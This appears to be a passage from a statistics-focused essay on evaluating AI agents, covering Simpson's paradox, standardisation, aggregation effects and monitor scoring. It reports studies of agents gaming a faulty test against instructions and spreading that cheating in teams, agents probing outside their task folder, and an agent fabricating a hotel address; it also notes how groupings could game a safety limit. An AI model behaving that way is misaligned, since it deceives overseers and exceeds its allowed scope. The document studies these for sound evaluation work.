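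The covariance split shows how both figures can be true. Suppose the judge's mark is the true score plus a random error that does not depend on the agent. A correlation of 0.41 within agents then implies that the error variance is about five times the variance of one agent's true scores. Averaging 50 outputs divides the error variance by 50, to about a tenth of the variance of one agent's true scores. If the agents' true averages vary as much as one agent's true scores do from game to game, the correlation across agents is 0.95, almost exactly what Mishler found. Across all 1,250 outputs pooled, it would be about 0.54.

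The 0.96 also depends on which agents Mishler compared. By the same calculation, if the variance between agents were a hundredth of the variance within them, the same judge with the same 50 outputs would reach only 0.48. The judge is therefore much less useful for choosing between two nearly equal agents unless the developer collects far more outputs. Mishler notes that halving the gap between two agents roughly quadruples the number of outputs needed.

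Averaging removes only random error. If a judge gives extra credit for polished writing, it will favour agents that write well, however many outputs it grades. The exact figures may not generalise, since Mishler used small models and did not try to optimise the agents or the judges. Still, the correlation was higher across agents than within them on all five tasks. This supports using averages to choose between agents, but it is also a strong reason not to use a judge to gate single outputs just because it ranks agents well.

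### From agents tested alone to teams

The converse mistake is to predict a group's behavior from tests of each member alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows that such predictions can be badly wrong for AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code tailored to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish, so an agent that made the faulty test pass was cheating.

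When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. From the solo tests, a developer would expect about one agent in a team of 16 to cheat. But if the other 15 agents saw that agent's accepted cheat in the record, about 14 of them would also cheat at the 94% rate.

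How often single agents cheated depended on one sentence in their instructions. When Vaid told them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

In terms of the covariance split, the model and its instructions stay the same, but each agent's risk depends on the others in its group. Ecological inference requires either assuming there is no such dependence or measuring it, and tests of single agents can't detect it. The dependence also makes a false allow more harmful. The automatic check in these experiments was a gate, and each cheat it accepted made further cheating more likely.

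Cheating still spread when the cheats were blocked. An AI reviewer that replaced the automatic check approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings worked better if they came early. After a teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, while 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted.

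Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted agent that always cheated, and every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating does not always spread.

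The results also differ between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the study provides much better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start in real use. The safest conclusion is that developers who plan to deploy agents in teams should test them in teams.

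### Recording outcomes for each decision

Outcomes recorded for single cases can show whether a pattern across groups holds for those cases. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) borrow a design for this from medicine, the cohort study, in which researchers follow a defined population, record behaviour as it occurs and see what happens afterwards. Jiang and Colditz treat each agent as a member of the population and its underlying model as its genes. They log every command so that they can check that the behaviour came before the outcome.

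Jiang and Colditz's first cohort had 200 agents built on nine models, and each agent completed 18 data-analysis tasks. They called an agent curious if it opened a file in its task folder that it did not need, and probing if it went beyond its assignment, for example by searching the system outside that folder. Of the 200 agents, 110 were curious at least once and 72 probed at least once. Given only those totals, the Duncan–Davis limits show that anywhere from 0% to 65% of the curious agents could have probed.

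Averages over time would also be misleading, because they hide a link between curiosity and probing within single tasks. In the command logs, the odds of probing were 1.96 times higher if the agent had already been curious in the same task than if it had never been curious, after adjusting for the model, the task and the number of commands so far. Yet curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the later twelve while probing stayed at 17% to 19% throughout, which might suggest that the two behaviours were unrelated.

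The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 1.08 to 3.55, so the link could be very weak. It also may not be causal, since something unmeasured could lead an agent to do both. Jiang and Colditz also warn that rates in their artificial environment may differ from those in real use. Even so, the logs are evidence about single cases, which are what a gate acts on. If a gate detected an agent opening an unneeded file, that would be some reason to monitor the next commands more closely, which neither the totals nor the trends would have justified.

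In a second cohort of 106 agents, about 30% of answers were wrong or missing. When two agents with the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. That figure would be about 42% if neither the model nor the task affected the result. Matching agents on both therefore removes more than half of the disagreement, but a gate would need further information about the particular run to predict the rest.

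For a gate on file quality, the developer would record each edit's agent and repository, the file's score before the edit, and whether the edit failed. A fairly small sample of these records can be more informative than a large set of totals. In the example with two repositories, the totals for 10,000 edits were consistent with a failure rate on poor files anywhere from 0% to 30%. If the true rate is 8.4%, checking 300 randomly chosen edits to poor files would estimate it to within about 3 points at 95% confidence. Showing that edits fail more often on poor files than on good ones takes more data. With 1,000 edits of each kind, the estimated difference of 3.8 points would have a margin of about 2 points if the edits are independent. Edits are not independent when agents share their work, as Vaid's did, and the developer would then need to sample whole teams.

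## Can pooling reverse a comparison?

In the example with two repositories, edits to poor files failed more often than edits to good files, both within each repository and overall. With other numbers, the overall comparison could have contradicted the comparison within each repository, which is known as Simpson's paradox. This matters most when choosing between agents that have done different work.

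Suppose a company tries two agents on 1,000 runs each. Its staff give agent A mostly easy work and agent B mostly hard work.

| | Easy runs that failed | Hard runs that failed | All runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 of 900 (1.0%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) |
| Agent B | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 120 of 800 (15%) | 121 of 1,000 (12.1%) |

Agent B fails less often than agent A on both easy and hard runs, yet its pooled failure rate is four times as high. This happens because hard runs make up 80% of the weight in B's pooled rate but only 10% in A's. A buyer who looked only at the last column would choose A, even though it did worse on both kinds of run.

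A smaller difference between the two mixes can also reverse the comparison. If 10% of A's runs are hard, B looks worse once more than about 17% of its own runs are hard.

Error bars don't protect against this reversal. The pooled gap of 9.2 points is about eight standard errors, while B's 5-point lead on hard runs is only 1.2 standard errors, so B's advantage could still be luck. With ten times as many runs at the same rates, B's lead would be clear in both strata. But the pooled gap would be 25 standard errors in the wrong direction, because more data reduces chance variation without changing the difference in the mix of runs.

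### Standardising the mix

The remedy is standardisation, which means recomputing both agents' rates with the same mix of strata. With equal shares of easy and hard runs, A's rate is (1% + 20%)/2 = 10.5% and B's is (0.5% + 15%)/2 = 7.75%. The company could also use either agent's actual mix.

| Mix used for both agents | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| A's mix, 10% hard | 2.9% | 1.95% |
| Equal mix, 50% hard | 10.5% | 7.75% |
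| B's mix, 80% hard | 16.2% | 12.1% |

B has the lower rate every time, and no other shared mix could change that. If both agents have the same shares w₁, w₂ and so on, the difference between their standardised rates is

A's rate − B's rate = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

where a and b are the two agents' failure rates in each stratum. If A's rate is higher in every stratum, every bracket is positive. The shares can't be negative, so the sum is positive too. A reversal is therefore impossible when both agents face the same mix. The size of the gap still depends on the mix, so a buyer should use its own.

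The pooled gap of 9.2 points also splits into a part due to the agents and a part due to their work. With the two mixes of work averaged, B's lower failure rates reduce its pooled rate by 2.5 points relative to A's, and its harder work raises it by 11.7.

Standardisation loses some precision. Under the equal mix, half of A's score comes from its 100 hard runs, so B's lead of 2.75 points has a standard error of 2.1. If A had no hard runs, its score could not be reweighted. It is better to give both agents the same tasks from the start or to assign tasks at random. Random assignment also tends to balance task properties that nobody recorded.

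### Admissions at Berkeley

The best-known real example concerns graduate admissions. In 1975, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell published a study in *Science* of 12,763 applications to the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. The university admitted 44% of 8,442 men and 35% of 4,321 women, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the figures for six departments.

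| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% of 825 | 82% of 108 |
| B | 63% of 560 | 68% of 25 |
| C | 37% of 325 | 34% of 593 |
| D | 33% of 417 | 35% of 375 |
| E | 28% of 191 | 24% of 393 |
| F | 6% of 373 | 7% of 341 |
| All six | 45% of 2,691 | 30% of 1,835 |

Just over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Weighting each department's admission rates by its total number of applicants gives standardised rates of 39% for men and 43% for women.

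The reversal is only partial, since men had the higher rate in departments C and E. When the direction of the gap varies between strata like this, the standardised result depends on which mix is used. Women lead by 7 points (51.5% to 44.5%) with the men's mix of departments, but both rates are 30.3% with the women's mix. Most of the women's lead comes from department A, where only 108 women applied. The six departments' decisions therefore provide little evidence of bias against women and no strong evidence of bias against men.

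### One set of numbers, two right answers

The more detailed table is not always the one to trust. *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1981) shows this by telling two stories about the same numbers.

In the first story, 40 patients receive a treatment and 40 do not. Of the treated patients, 50% recover, compared with 40% of the untreated. But among men, 60% of the treated and 70% of the untreated recover, and among women, 20% and 30% do. The treatment looks better overall because the doctor gave it mostly to men, who recover more often anyway. A new patient should not take the treatment, even if nobody knows the patient's sex.

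The second story replaces the treatment with a white variety of plant, no treatment with a black variety, recovery with a high yield, and men and women with tall and short plants. The white variety is 10 points better overall but 10 points worse among both tall and short plants. In this story, however, the farmer should plant the white variety.

Lindley and Novick explain the difference through exchangeability, a judgement about which earlier cases a new case resembles. A new patient resembles earlier patients of the same sex, but not the treated group as a whole, which was mostly male only because of the doctor's choices. A new white plant does resemble the earlier white plants as a whole, and is as likely as they were to grow tall.

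In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013), the computer scientist Judea Pearl explains the paradox in terms of causes. He states a theorem that accounts for people's surprise at reversals. If an action makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup, it must also make that outcome more likely overall, as long as the action does not change the subgroups' relative sizes. The treatment meets this condition because it cannot change a patient's sex. The choice of plant variety does not, because variety can change a plant's height, and growing tall is part of how the white variety achieves its yield.

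Pearl also gives a test for choosing strata, called the back-door criterion. The analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Stratifying by a variable Z gives the effect of an action X on an outcome Y if two conditions hold:

- Z is not an effect of X.
- Z blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. Such a path links them without X causing Y, as when a patient's sex affects both the doctor's choice of treatment and the patient's recovery.

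The diagram has to be based on knowledge of how the data arose. Two diagrams can fit the same numbers equally well but require different tables, so no statistical test on those numbers can show which diagram is correct.

### Assigned tasks and chosen tools

A good working rule for AI agents is to stratify by what is fixed before the agent acts, such as its assigned task, and not by what the agent chooses to do.

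The numbers in the table for agents A and B could also describe a different case, in which both agents receive the same 1,000 tasks. The "easy runs" are now those in which the agent worked on a test copy of a database, and the "hard runs" are those in which it chose to work on the live one. Agent B fails less often than A with either database, but it used the live one for 800 tasks, compared with A's 100. The pooled rates of 2.9% for A and 12.1% for B are now the right ones for judging total risk. Standardising to equal use of the two databases would make B look safer, because it would remove the effect of B choosing the live database more often, which is what makes B riskier.

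The rates for each tool are useful for other decisions. A gate that checks a proposed command on the live database should use the failure rate for such commands, since the agent has already chosen the tool. An operator who plans to remove access to the live database will care about the failure rate on the test copy, though that rate may change once the agent has to do all its work there. If the operator picks the tool instead of the agent, the tool is part of the assignment and should be one of the strata. The length of a run, the number of retries and whether the agent asked for help should not be strata, because they are usually results of the agent's behaviour.

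The right comparison at Berkeley also depended on its purpose. Applicants chose a department before it decided on their applications, so splitting the data by department is right for judging the departments' decisions. But that split would not show whether the university had steered women away from departments A and B.

Pearl warns that stratifying by a variable can mislead even when the variable was fixed in advance. Suppose agents A and B each fail on 20% of tasks that involve fragile code and 2% of other tasks. Half of each agent's tasks involve fragile code, so both have a pooled failure rate of 11%. Cautious managers all use A and mark every task as sensitive. Other managers all use B and mark only the tasks with fragile code. The marks don't affect the work. Among marked tasks, A fails 11% of the time and B fails 20% of the time, because all of B's marked tasks involve fragile code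 and only half of A's do. Before stratifying by a label, an evaluator needs to know why people applied it as well as when.

### Crash rates and road types

Comparisons of driver-assistance systems can go wrong in the same way if they pool motorway and city driving. Drivers tend to use these systems on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The figures below are invented, and the rates are crashes per million miles.

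| | Motorway rate | City rate | Share of miles on motorways | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 0.6 | 2.4 | 95% | 0.69 |
| System off | 0.5 | 2.0 | 30% | 1.55 |

Crashes are 20% more common with the system on, both on motorways and in cities, but the pooled crash rate with it on is less than half the rate with it off. If miles were split equally between motorways and cities, the pooled rates would be 1.5 with the system on and 1.25 with it off.

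Road type is a suitable variable to stratify by because the driver is normally on the road before switching the system on. Weather, the driver's age and the car's age may also need stratifying. Whether the driver took over before the crash is different because it can depend on how the system behaved. An analyst who counted only crashes with the system still on would miss crashes in which it handed back control too late.

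### Coding agents and task types

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub from five coding agents with different workloads. Project maintainers accepted 82.1% of the documentation changes but only 66.1% of the new features. Across all task types, acceptance ranged from 55.4% for performance improvements to 84.0% for routine chores. An agent that wrote mostly documentation could therefore seem better than one that built features.

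The agents' overall rates differ by 16 points, from 61.6% for Devin to 77.9% for OpenAI's Codex, and on bug fixes the gap between those two is 37 points. Pinna and colleagues argue that task type outweighs the differences between agents for most tasks. That is true of some comparisons, but the choice of agent still matters a great deal to a buyer who mostly needs bugs fixed.

Even a strong effect of task type on acceptance does little to distort the ranking unless the agents have very different task mixes. Documentation made up 8.6% to 16.9% of pull requests, depending on the agent. Because acceptance differed by 16 points between documentation and features, that range could shift an agent's overall rate by only about 1.3 points.

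Standardising properly requires a rate for every combination of agent and task. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) give these rates in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* for all 33,596 pull requests in the collection from which Pinna and colleagues drew theirs. The table applies the overall mix of ten task types to each agent. It uses rounded rates and leaves out two very rare types.

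| Agent | Accepted, own mix | Accepted, shared mix |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| Cursor | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| Claude Code | 59.1% | 59.5% |
| Devin | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 42.8% |

No ranking reverses, and no agent's rate moves by more than about half a point. Codex has the highest rate in eight of the ten task types. It narrowly trails Claude Code on build changes, but Claude Code made only eight of those. It also trails Cursor on changes to automated testing and release, of which Cursor made 16.

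The selection of pull requests made much more difference than the mix of tasks. Devin is 11 points ahead of Copilot in the full collection but 6 points behind in the smaller set. Pinna and colleagues kept only pull requests that were closed, came from projects with permissive licences, and had a comment or review from someone other than the creator. These filters kept 44% of Copilot's pull requests and only 9% of Codex's. We can't tell from the published totals which filter caused the reversal. The requirement for a comment or review is the most worrying. People may respond to a pull request because of what the agent produced, so selecting on their responses is like stratifying by the agent's own behaviour.

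The comparison also depends on dates. Devin's records start five months before Copilot's, and Devin's acceptance rate rose over time. In the 11 weeks for which all five agents have records, Devin and Copilot are tied at 68.0%. Adjusting for date is easier to defend, since the date of a task does not depend on the agent's work.

These acceptance rates don't measure safety. A maintainer can merge code with a security hole or reject harmless code that the project doesn't want. Rahman and colleagues found no review comments on 98.2% of Codex's pull requests, so its high acceptance rate may partly reflect light scrutiny. To compare safety, researchers would have to follow the merged code and record the harm it caused.

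### Pull requests with a co-author

The closest thing to a complete reversal in agent data comes from the same collection. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether maintainers are more likely to merge an agent's work if a human has contributed. They treated a line naming a co-author in the commit record as a sign of human involvement.

| Agent | Share with a co-author | Merged, with co-author | Merged, without |
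|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Copilot | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Devin | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% |
| Cursor | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% |
| All five pooled | 32.0% | 53.8% | 79.8% |

In the pooled data, the merge rate for co-authored pull requests is 26 percentage points lower than for the rest, even though it is higher for four of the five agents. Codex produced 65% of all the pull requests, got most of them merged and hardly ever named a co-author, so it dominates the pooled rate for work without one. When both groups are weighted to the overall mix of agents, the merge rates are about 70% with a co-author and 61% without.

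Yu and colleagues call this a textbook case of Simpson's paradox. It falls just short of the strict definition because the comparison for Codex goes in the opposite direction, and only the gaps for Copilot and Devin are clearly different from zero.

Even those two gaps may have little to do with human help. When the researchers compared pull requests within the same repository, Devin's gap fell from 33.5 points to 1.6. Copilot's was still 36 points, but more than half of its pull requests without a co-author were labelled as unfinished drafts. Among pull requests with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), Copilot's gap was 4.8 points and no longer statistically significant. Only 38 of those lacked a co-author, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

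Pearl's criterion supports adjusting for repository, because the repository is settled before the work begins. The restriction to several commits is more doubtful, because a human who helps may add commits. The number of commits would then be partly a result of the help, and holding it fixed would remove some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

A follow-up with more data weakens the case for a consistent reversal. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, examined 71,677 pull requests by six agents. Co-authored pull requests again did worse in the pooled data, by 21.8 points, but did better by 23.7 points when Codex was excluded. However, Cursor's gap had changed from +3.7 points to −10.6. After adjustment for agent, task, size, number of commits and earlier activity in the repository, the estimated difference ranged from −1.3 to +1.7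 points, depending on which pull requests the analysis kept. Every 95% interval included zero.

The same study shows a risk of training a gate on pooled records. In a simple model that predicted merging without data on the agent or repository, having a co-author was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of a merge. When the researchers added the agent, the repository's history and details of the workflow, having a co-author was associated with 4.2 times the odds. Neither figure measures a causal effect, but a gate built on the first model would treat human involvement as a bad sign.

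### Losses hidden by larger gains

Much of what people call Simpson's paradox in AI evaluation is masking, in which a pooled gain hides a loss in one group. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das studied an example in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026). They used questions from the BBQ benchmark to train three small language models to give less biased answers about gender. The training method shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. They then tested the models on other attributes, such as age, religion and physical appearance.

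In the pooled results, accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models, with average gains of 14.5%, 7.6% and 3.7%. But on BBQ's ambiguous questions, accuracy for physical appearance fell significantly in all three models, and one model also did worse on sexual orientation and disability. A wrong answer to such a question singles out a person without evidence, which is the behaviour the training was meant to reduce.

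Paraschou and colleagues link their findings to Simpson's paradox, but pooling could not have reversed the comparison, because each model answered the same questions before and after training. On the half of the questions where the passage gave the answer, accuracy rose for every attribute. For physical appearance, this gain was larger than the loss on ambiguous questions, so pooled accuracy rose.

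Separating the two kinds of question would not have revealed the decline on physical appearance, because average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose by about 3% in each model. An evaluator would also have had to separate the attributes. Some of the gains also had nothing to do with fairness. Before training, Mistral 7B often failed to answer in the required format, and its share of valid answers rose by several points afterward.

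Averages can also mask differences between models. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), pairs of models with similar overall accuracy in English differed by a median of 1.2 points overall, but typically by 4.5 to 5 points within categories. A buyer who treats two such models as interchangeable could lose several points of accuracy on the subject that matters most to the buyer's work.

The better model sometimes differs between strata. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) reports that 7 of 15 pairs of models changed order between languages. GPT-4o scored 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4 in English and 11.3 points lower in Spanish. Despite the title, this is a crossover, not Simpson's paradox, because neither model leads in every language. Standardisation can't produce a single winner here, because the result depends on the mix of languages. If a buyer uses only these two languages,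 GPT-4o has the higher average when more than 24% of the work is in English, and GPT-5.4 has it otherwise.

### Where reversals are likely

Complete reversals seem to be rare in published AI evaluations, while masking is common. The co-authorship data come closest to a reversal, but they compare ways of working rather than the safety of agents. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found gains and losses that cancelled out, but its pooled changes did not contradict a consistent pattern across benchmarks.

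Reversals are rare partly because most benchmarks give every agent the same tasks, which rules out a reversal as long as every task counts. The risk is much higher with data from real use, where customers may give their hardest work to the agent they trust most, which can leave a good agent with a worse incident rate than a weaker one.

Two agents tested on the same benchmark can still be scored on different mixes of easy and hard tasks if evaluators discard some runs. Suppose one agent often runs out of time on hard tasks and the evaluator drops those runs. Its remaining tasks are easier than those of a rival that finishes, so its failure rate falls. Running out of time results from the agent's own behaviour, so the evaluator should keep every assigned task in the total and report unfinished runs as a separate outcome.

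## How much does the score depend on the unit counted?

Evaluators who give two agents the same tasks and keep every run still have to decide what to count. One evaluator may report the share of steps that broke a rule, and another the share of transcripts that contain such a step. For the same agent, the second figure can be fifty times the first. Geographers have faced a similar choice since the 1930s. They often have only totals or averages for areas such as counties, and drawing different boundaries around the same people would change those statistics. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, traces the problem's name to a 1979 study by Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor.

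### Correlations in Cleveland and Iowa

In 1934, Gehlke and Biehl merged census tracts in Cleveland into larger areas to see how correlations would change. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, a thesis chapter, gives their results. One correlation strengthened steadily from −0.502 to −0.763 as the areas grew. Another started at −0.563, weakened at first and ended at −0.621. Correlations are often stronger for larger units, as they were in Robinson's census figures, but the second series shows that merging units can also weaken them.

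The covariance split explains why merging areas can change a correlation. Merging moves some of the variance and covariance inside the new areas, where the published averages no longer show it. If merging halves the variance of both measurements but removes only a fifth of their covariance, a correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.40 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.64. If it halves the variances but removes more than half of the covariance, the correlation weakens.

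Openshaw and Taylor studied the 99 counties of Iowa, where the correlation between the share of older residents and the Republican share of the vote in 1968 was 0.3466. They used a computer to group the counties into larger zones in thousands of ways. The program picked a few counties at random as starting points and added random neighbours until every county belonged to a zone. It then recalculated the correlation for each grouping.

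The table shows the results of repeating this experiment with 1,000 random maps for each number of zones. The correlation across counties is 0.22 in these data, which differ slightly from the original set.

| Number of zones | Lowest correlation | Mean | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 48 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 24 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| 12 | −0.18 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
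| 6 | −0.36 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

With six zones, an analyst free to choose the map could report a moderate negative correlation or an almost perfect positive one. These random maps don't quite support the claim, sometimes made, that Iowa's counties can produce any correlation at all. The extremes are also uncommon, since the six-zone correlations have a standard deviation of 0.22.

In Openshaw and Taylor's results, the correlations clustered at or near the original county value, but the means in the table rise as the zones get larger. This may be because Openshaw averaged the county percentages within each zone, while the figures above come from adding up people and votes, which gives populous counties more weight.

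### Scale and zoning effects

Geographers divide the MAUP into two effects. The scale effect is the change in a statistic when small units are merged into larger ones or large units are split. In Iowa, it raised the mean correlation from 0.22 to 0.59. The zoning effect is the change when the boundaries move but the number of units stays about the same. It accounts for the spread from −0.36 to 0.99 among maps with six zones.

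Even a simple average can depend on the units counted. Wong used the 2000 census to calculate the mean of two population shares over three sets of areas in Washington, D.C.

| Areas | Number | Mean non-white share | Mean share aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 1 | 69.2% | 12.2% |
| Census tracts | 188 | 72.4% | 12.0% |
| Block groups (parts of tracts) | 433 | 71.8% | 13.1% |
| ZIP code areas | 27 | 56.1% | 11.5% |

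Wong treats the gap between tracts and ZIP code areas as a zoning effect. UCGIS's *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, a reference entry for geographers, uses that term only when the sets being compared have the same number of units. There are seven times as many tracts as ZIP code areas, so by that definition the 16-point gap in the non-white share combines scale and zoning effects.

These means differ because they count every area equally, whatever its population. If Wong had weighted each area by its population, any set of boundaries that covered the city would have given 69.2%. Likewise, in safety evaluation, a total or a pooled rate that counts every instance once does not depend on how an evaluator groups the instances. Grouping does affect an unweighted mean of group rates, the rate in the worst group, the share of groups with any failure, and correlations between groups.

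The effect also depends on which cases are grouped together. Wong points out that merging areas with identical values changes nothing. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* tested this with artificial data for 400 regions, merged at random into 40 connected cells. Merging removed about 58% of the covariance between two variables when neighbouring regions had similar values, and about 96% when neighbours tended to differ.

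### Remedies and their limits

Some geographers don't accept that the MAUP is a problem. They argue that different processes operate in a street and in a region, so results at the two scales should differ. This is a good answer to the scale effect, but it doesn't explain why two maps with six zones each should give different results.

Others look for statistics that barely change with scale. Wong describes limited success, with solutions that work only for particular subjects, and concludes that there is no general solution. The zoning effect may be easier to handle, because an analyst can estimate what the data would look like within different boundaries, but this requires assuming how people are distributed inside each of the old areas.

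Designers can also draw zones so that each contains similar people, which reduces the variation lost by averaging. This also gives them a lot of freedom. *Designing Zoning Systems for representation of socio-economic data* notes that the same data and style of map still allow "almost an infinity of alternative maps".

The remedy that carries over best to agents is to repeat the analysis with several sets of units and report the range of results. This shows readers whether the choice of unit affects the score, though it doesn't identify the right unit.

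### Sixty bad steps

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 transcripts of 50 steps each, and 60 of the 50,000 steps break a safety rule. The table compares two ways those 60 steps could be distributed.

| | Packed into 3 transcripts | Spread over 60 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Bad steps per bad transcript | 20 | 1 |
| Share of steps that are bad | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Share of transcripts with a bad step | 0.3% | 6% |

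This is a scale effect, and a simple formula gives its size:

transcript rate = step rate × steps per transcript ÷ bad steps per bad transcript

In the packed case, the share of transcripts with at least one bad step is 0.12% × 50 ÷ 20 = 0.3%. In the spread case, it is 0.12% × 50 ÷ 1 = 6%. If every step had an independent 0.12% chance of being bad, the share would be 5.8%, close to the spread case. An evaluator who publishes only the step rate and the average transcript length therefore leaves out how much the failures cluster.

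With a pass mark of 1%, the agent passes in both cases if the evaluator counts steps. If the evaluator counts transcripts, the agent passes when the bad steps are concentrated in a few transcripts and fails when they are spread across many.

Clustering also makes the step rate less certain. If transcripts are independent of one another, the 95% interval for the step rate is about 0.09% to 0.15% in the spread case. In the packed case, where all the failures come from three transcripts, it is roughly 0.02% to 0.35%.

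Counting steps can also change which of two agents looks safer. Suppose agent C takes 20 steps per task and agent D takes 100. Each does 1,000 tasks, and no transcript contains more than one bad step.

| | Steps | Bad steps | Step rate | Transcript rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 20,000 | 20 | 0.10% | 2% |
| Agent D | 100,000 | 50 | 0.05% | 5% |

D has half the step rate of C but spoils two and a half times as many tasks. A buyer who needs 1,000 tasks done should prefer C. D's step rate is lower only because D takes more steps to do the same work. A developer could lower any agent's step rate by splitting its harmless commands into smaller ones.

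Zoning effects also occur with agents. Suppose an agent runs around the clock, and a weekly maintenance job goes wrong from 23:30 to 00:30. An evaluator who counts days from midnight to midnight finds two bad days a week (29% of days), but counting from noon to noon gives only one (14%).

How transcripts are grouped matters even more if the worst group decides the result. In the spread case, the 1,000 transcripts can be divided into ten groups of 100. If the groups are customers and each has six bad transcripts, the worst group has a failure rate of 6%. If the groups are tools and all 60 bad transcripts involve the same tool, the worst group has a rate of 60%. The pooled rate is 6% either way. A developer could therefore pass a limit on the worst group by grouping by customer, without changing the agent.

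### Where the comparison with maps fails

The same work can easily be divided into steps in different ways. One agent can bundle five operations into a single shell command, while another would make five separate tool calls. A scaffold that hands work to helper agents may record everything in one transcript or in ten. Differences in scores between scaffolds may therefore reflect how they log work rather than how safe the agents are.

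Unlike the randomly drawn zones in Iowa, which residents don't experience as units, a task usually has a boundary that the evaluator didn't invent. A person asks for something, and the agent either delivers it safely or doesn't. This is a good reason to prefer tasks to steps for predicting what a customer will experience. The reason is weaker for agents that work continuously or take on several requests in one session.

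Evaluators also have better data than most geographers, who can't recover the individuals behind a census table. An evaluator with full logs can count the same events by step, transcript or customer and compare the results. This is not always possible. Anthropic's researchers, for example, could not reliably link their sample of tool calls into sessions.

Finally, steps happen in order, and one mistake can cause the next. An agent that misreads which database it is connected to may then issue 19 commands that are harmful only because of that error. Counting 20 bad steps is right for someone who has to repair the damage, while a developer looking for faults may prefer to count one. Neighbouring counties can influence each other too, but their problems rarely begin in a single county.

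### Detecting a bad transcript and finding the bad step

A monitor can judge whole transcripts well but individual steps badly. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 596 transcripts of agents that faced no attacker, though some still went wrong. In one, a hotel lookup fails and the agent makes up the address. The transcripts average 24 steps, and most are synthetic. 430 of them contain at least one risky step, with 978 risky steps in total.

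By those figures, 72% of the transcripts are risky but only about 7% of the steps are. A monitor that approved everything would be correct on about 93% of steps and 28% of transcripts. A monitor biased toward calling things unsafe scores better when the unit is a transcript. On the 536 synthetic transcripts, a rule that called every one unsafe would be right 74.6% of the time. AgentDoG-Qwen-7B, a model built to monitor agents, was right 73.3% of the time and labelled only 7% of the safe transcripts as safe.

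Wang and colleagues therefore use F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of risky cases found. The table gives scores out of 100. For the first task, the score is the average of two F1 scores, one for safe transcripts and one for risky ones.

| Task | Trained people | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the transcript is risky | 91.0 | 80.3 | 76.1 |
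| Find the risky steps | 89.6 | 59.4 | 56.6 |
| Find them and name one of 5 kinds of failure | 81.6 | 45.9 | 44.7 |
| Find them and name one of 12 kinds of failure | 73.2 | 36.1 | 36.7 |

The 36.7 was the best result in the main comparison, though Opus reached 37.9 with extended reasoning switched off. Less than half of the fall from 80 for whole transcripts to 36.7 comes from the change of unit. Sonnet loses 21 points when it has to find the steps and another 23 when it also has to name the failure. Some of the second loss arises because the annotators followed a fixed order of priority when a step fit several kinds of failure, and the models' instructions did not fully explain that order.

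The scores for finding steps are also generous, because a prediction counts as correct if it falls within three steps of the right one. That is a window of seven steps in transcripts that average 24 steps. In effect, Wang and colleagues score the models on finding a short stretch of the transcript, and requiring the exact step could only lower the scores or leave them the same.

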